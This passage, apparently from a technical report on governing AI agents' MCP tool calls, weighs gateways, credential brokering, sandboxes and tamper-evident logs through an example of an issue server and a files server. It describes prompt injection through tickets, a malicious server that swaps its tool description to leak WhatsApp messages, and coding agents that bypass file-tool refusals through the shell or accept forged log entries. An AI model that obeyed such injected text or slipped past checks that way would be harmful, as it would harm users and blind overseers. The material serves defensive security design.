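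| Container runtime | No for tool calls, because someone can start the same server without it. Largely yes for the file and network access of a server inside the container. | Mostly. A contained server can't change its own limits unless the runtime has a flaw, as Docker's gateway did. | No. It relies on the container software and the kernel. |

All four fail the first requirement for tool calls. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) acknowledges this limit for a wrapper that signs a record of each call. The wrapper's mediation is complete only if the agent has no other channel, such as a shell or a built-in tool for web requests.

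Maxwell also tested the wrapper's records against tampering, and the software detected a change to each of 200 signed records. This protection lasts only while the signing key stays secret, so the wrapper needs its own user account or a container if untrusted programs run on the same machine. A signature also can't reveal a call that never reached the wrapper.

Even a checkpoint in the operating system, which all programs depend on, can leave gaps. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental system whose kernel checks tool calls. Its developer first claimed that the kernel checked all 123 paths from an agent to the system, but withdrew the claim after a later test counted 59 paths, of which the kernel checked 43. The kernel did check every MCP tool call, but the unchecked paths included six ways for a program to make requests directly to the kernel. A company should list the paths to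 its own data in the same way before it calls a checkpoint complete.

The requirement for a small, testable mechanism conflicts with what companies want from a gateway. The simplest intermediary Gaikwad defines is a relay that forwards every message unchanged. A developer could test it thoroughly, but it can't refuse individual calls. His most complete design has seven layers, including routing, retries and policy, all of which need testing. Companies can get closer to Anderson's standard by separating the code that allows or refuses calls from the rest.

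### What can a server do without a credential?

Suppose Ana starts her own copy of the issue server outside the gateway. The tracker accepts only requests with a valid token, so if the company keeps the only working token behind the gateway, Ana's copy will run but the tracker will reject all its requests.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this idea by placing a broker between agents and the cloud infrastructure they manage. Every interface that can change the infrastructure accepts only the broker's credentials, so the broker can check every change without controlling which programs an agent starts. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns of the opposite case, in which a client can bypass an MCP server's controls by using a token directly with the service behind it.

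The credential argument works only if the company controls every credential the tracker accepts. Ana's old token may still be in another host's configuration or a script, so the company has to revoke it. If the tracker lets users create their own tokens, the company has to restrict that too. And if Ana is logged in to the tracker in her browser, an agent that can operate the browser can act through her login without a token.

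The token's location also matters. If the token is kept on a company machine, Ana's programs can't read it. If a wrapper on her laptop passes it to an issue server running under her account, other programs in that account may be able to obtain it. A local wrapper can still check calls, but the credential argument is much weaker in that case.

A checkpoint on outbound requests can also hold the credential. *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does*, an article by the vendor OneCLI, argues for keeping credentials out of the agent's environment and having a network gateway add one to each permitted request. A rule against deleting code repositories then applies whether the request comes from an MCP tool, a command-line program or a script. Such a gateway covers more of an agent's activity than an MCP gateway does, but its rules apply to API operations rather than tools.

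Withholding a token doesn't limit the files server, because the server doesn't use one. Any copy running under Ana's account can open the files she can. To make the checkpoint unavoidable for this server, the company has to control which programs may start or which files they may open.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) takes the second approach. It intercepts an agent's running tools' requests for files and network connections before the kernel carries them out. A language model judges whether each access is necessary and safe for the agent's task, and AgentBouncer reuses the decision if the same request recurs during that run. It can refuse access to Ana's SSH keys and let the rest of the tool's work continue. But nobody can test a language model's judgement completely, so this design gives up Anderson's third requirement for better coverage. AgentBouncer also wouldn't cover a files server that Ana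 starts separately from the agent.

A company could instead make the files server depend on a credential. If Ana's sensitive documents were in a storage service with its own login, the company could keep that login behind a gateway, as it does with the tracker's token. This would protect only documents that have no copy on the laptop.

### Do local calls belong behind a gateway at all?

The argument against mediating local calls has two premises: that a stdio server shares its host's trust boundary, and that an agent with a command shell can do the same things without MCP.

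According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a client and its stdio server may run with the same privileges, and a malicious server can already execute code because the client has started it. MCP's official libraries therefore don't try to protect one from the other. A malicious files server could copy Ana's documents as soon as it starts, without waiting for a call that a gateway could refuse.

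However, a company can change this default arrangement. The same policy warns that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves it to whoever runs the servers to isolate them by reducing their privileges. A container or a separate user account creates a boundary between the server and the rest of Ana's files.

Sharing a trust boundary also doesn't make every call safe. If hidden instructions in a ticket lead the model to call `delete_project`, an issue server with no malicious code will still delete the project. A checkpoint can block that call even if the company trusts the server's code.

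*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise about the shell with thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Access checks in these agents applied to individual tools and not to the whole process, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell. A checkpoint on the files server alone would leave the same gap. According to Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic's deployment guidance suggests that application skills or command-line tools can often handle local work, and presents MCP as the way to reach remote services.

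But the premise doesn't hold for every host or every server. In a chat application without a shell, the files server may be the model's only way to open Ana's documents. And if the company has secured the tracker's credentials, a shell gives an agent no extra access to the tracker, because the agent still lacks the token.

If an agent has a shell, a company can govern that too. Strands Agents' *Strands Shell MCP Server* describes a sandboxed shell that an agent can use over MCP and that gives it access to other MCP tools. Wazuh's security product documentation, *MCP proxy*, recommends a second guard for Claude Code that collects shell commands and file writes, because no MCP proxy receives them.

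Runlayer's *MCP vs. CLI* argues that MCP gives each tool a defined interface that a company can limit and audit, while a raw shell gives an agent broad access that is hard to constrain. Runlayer sells a product that governs both MCP and shell activity, but the point is sound. A rule can match the name `delete_project` in a tool call, while many different shell commands could delete the same project. The benefit is small if the agent also has an unrestricted shell.

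Those who want local calls to go through a gateway cite third-party code, poisoned tool descriptions and the need for records. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends running servers locally when possible, but also putting their code through an organisation's most stringent review. Malicious code is a better argument for a sandbox than for a gateway, because the code can act before any tool call arrives.

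A gateway can also check for poisoned tool descriptions. NSA recounts a demonstration in which a client connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, whose tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. To avoid suspicion, the malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use. A gateway that covered only the WhatsApp server would never have received the malicious description, but one that covered both servers and stored the approved descriptions could have caught the switch.

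Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, are more pessimistic. They took ten MCP security problems from a list by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and judged that five are best addressed in the server, two in the gateway and three in the protocol. They put poisoned tool descriptions in the protocol group because a language model can't reliably separate data from instructions. In their one case study, the developers of a commercial file-transfer server tried to mark untrusted text but failed because MCP had no support for such markings.

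Their analysis takes the server developer's point of view and doesn't evaluate defences in the host. They are right that no filter can reliably recognise every harmful description, but detecting a changed description, as mcp-context-protector does, is easier.

Krakauer and Schaad assigned two problems to the gateway, missing audit records and unauthorised servers. The need for audit records is the strongest reason to mediate local calls. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal details. The host could keep the log instead, but Li, Huang and colleagues found that agents write their own audit logs. All three coding agents also accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as a message from the user. A checkpoint that the agent can't modify would give an investigator better evidence.

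None of these arguments means that the files server must use HTTP. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, strongly recommends stdio for local servers. Stdio avoids DNS rebinding, an attack in which a malicious web page tricks the browser into contacting a service on the user's own machine. The guidance also requires a sandbox for local servers and warns that an all-local setup may not be secure enough for sensitive data. If a server must stay on the laptop, it's usually better to sandbox it and check its calls there than to convert them to HTTP for a remote gateway.

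### Where else can a company enforce its rules?

Many security teams treat the gateway as one control among several. For each way that MCP can fail, InfoQ recommends finding the earliest enforcement point that a company can trust. If a server might pass harmful text to a command shell, that point is the server's own code and its automated tests. If a server might leak a token, it is the network rules and the token's permissions. InfoQ divides these controls into four layers and finds that the gateway contributes partially to only two of them.

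InfoQ counted thirty published MCP vulnerabilities in the first sixty days of 2026. In thirteen of them, a server passed unchecked input to a shell or a program that executes code. A gateway that checks only the tool's name would forward harmful input, so the server's developer still has to fix the flaw.

Companies that sell or run gateways also describe them as part of a larger system. Docker's *MCP Security* separates four concerns: the server's supply chain, its isolation, the mediation of its calls, and which tools each client may use. Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind its API gateway, as one of four layers. That advice is for remote servers, so it doesn't settle what to do with Ana's files server. For isolation, the Coalition for Secure AI advises against relying on ordinary containers as a strong security boundary and suggests adding a stronger sandbox.

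Others treat the host as the main enforcement point. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes a host that intercepts each tool call and passes it on only if a user or a policy approves. According to the paper, researchers treat human approval as the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. Pipekit's stdio server, for example, has no approval step and leaves that decision to the client, according to Pipekit's *Security and Transports*. If the client doesn't support MCP's markings for destructive tools, Pipekit tells users to assume that the agent can call every tool without asking.

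The host can use Ana's conversation to check whether she wanted a call, and it can control the shell and other built-in tools that don't use MCP. But most of the open-source hosts that Majeed and colleagues studied have no approval step, and users can often turn approval prompts off. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore suggests settings that ordinary users can't change. Even a well-designed host controls only its own calls, so Ana could avoid its checks by using another host.

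MCP's maintainers are still working on this question. According to Model Context Protocol, the protocol's security group regards interceptors, which are components that can inspect, change or reject a message, as the primary enforcement point for security decisions made while a system is running. The group's agenda also includes isolating stdio servers and keeping tamper-evident records of tool calls, so companies shouldn't expect the protocol to provide either yet.

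### Which arrangement fits each server?

Hoop divides stdio servers into those a company can run centrally as shared connections and those that have to run on each user's machine because they need that user's files and credentials. The company can run the issue server centrally if it can move the server's token, but the files server has to run on each user's machine.

The issue server should run on a company machine, behind a gateway with a bridge. Each user needs a separate process with their own tracker token. The gateway can allow `create_issue` and refuse `delete_project`, and a container can limit the server's connections to the tracker. The company should then revoke the tokens on employees' laptops and delete the old server entries. Future AGI's *How to Connect Claude Code to MCP Gateway* warns that leaving direct entries in place gives the agent two paths to the same tools.

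With those measures in place, the checkpoint is close to unavoidable for agents that reach the tracker through its API. The measures don't cover Ana's browser login or any new token the tracker lets her create. The model can still copy `budget.txt` into a ticket through a permitted call, unless the gateway checks the ticket's text.

**The files server** should stay on Ana's laptop, in a container with no network access and only the folders it needs. Those folders should be read-only unless she wants the assistant to change her documents. A wrapper or container runtime can check each call against the company's rules and send a log to a central system. This checkpoint should run under a separate account if possible, so Ana's other programs can't alter its rules or records.

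This arrangement governs the approved files server but doesn't make its checkpoint unavoidable. Another copy of the server running under Ana's account, or an agent with an unrestricted shell, can still open her documents without passing through the checkpoint. The company can reduce this risk by controlling which programs run on its laptops and by sandboxing agents that have a shell. The approved server's results can still reach a model in the cloud. If the company can't accept that for certain documents, it should keep them out of the folders the server can read.
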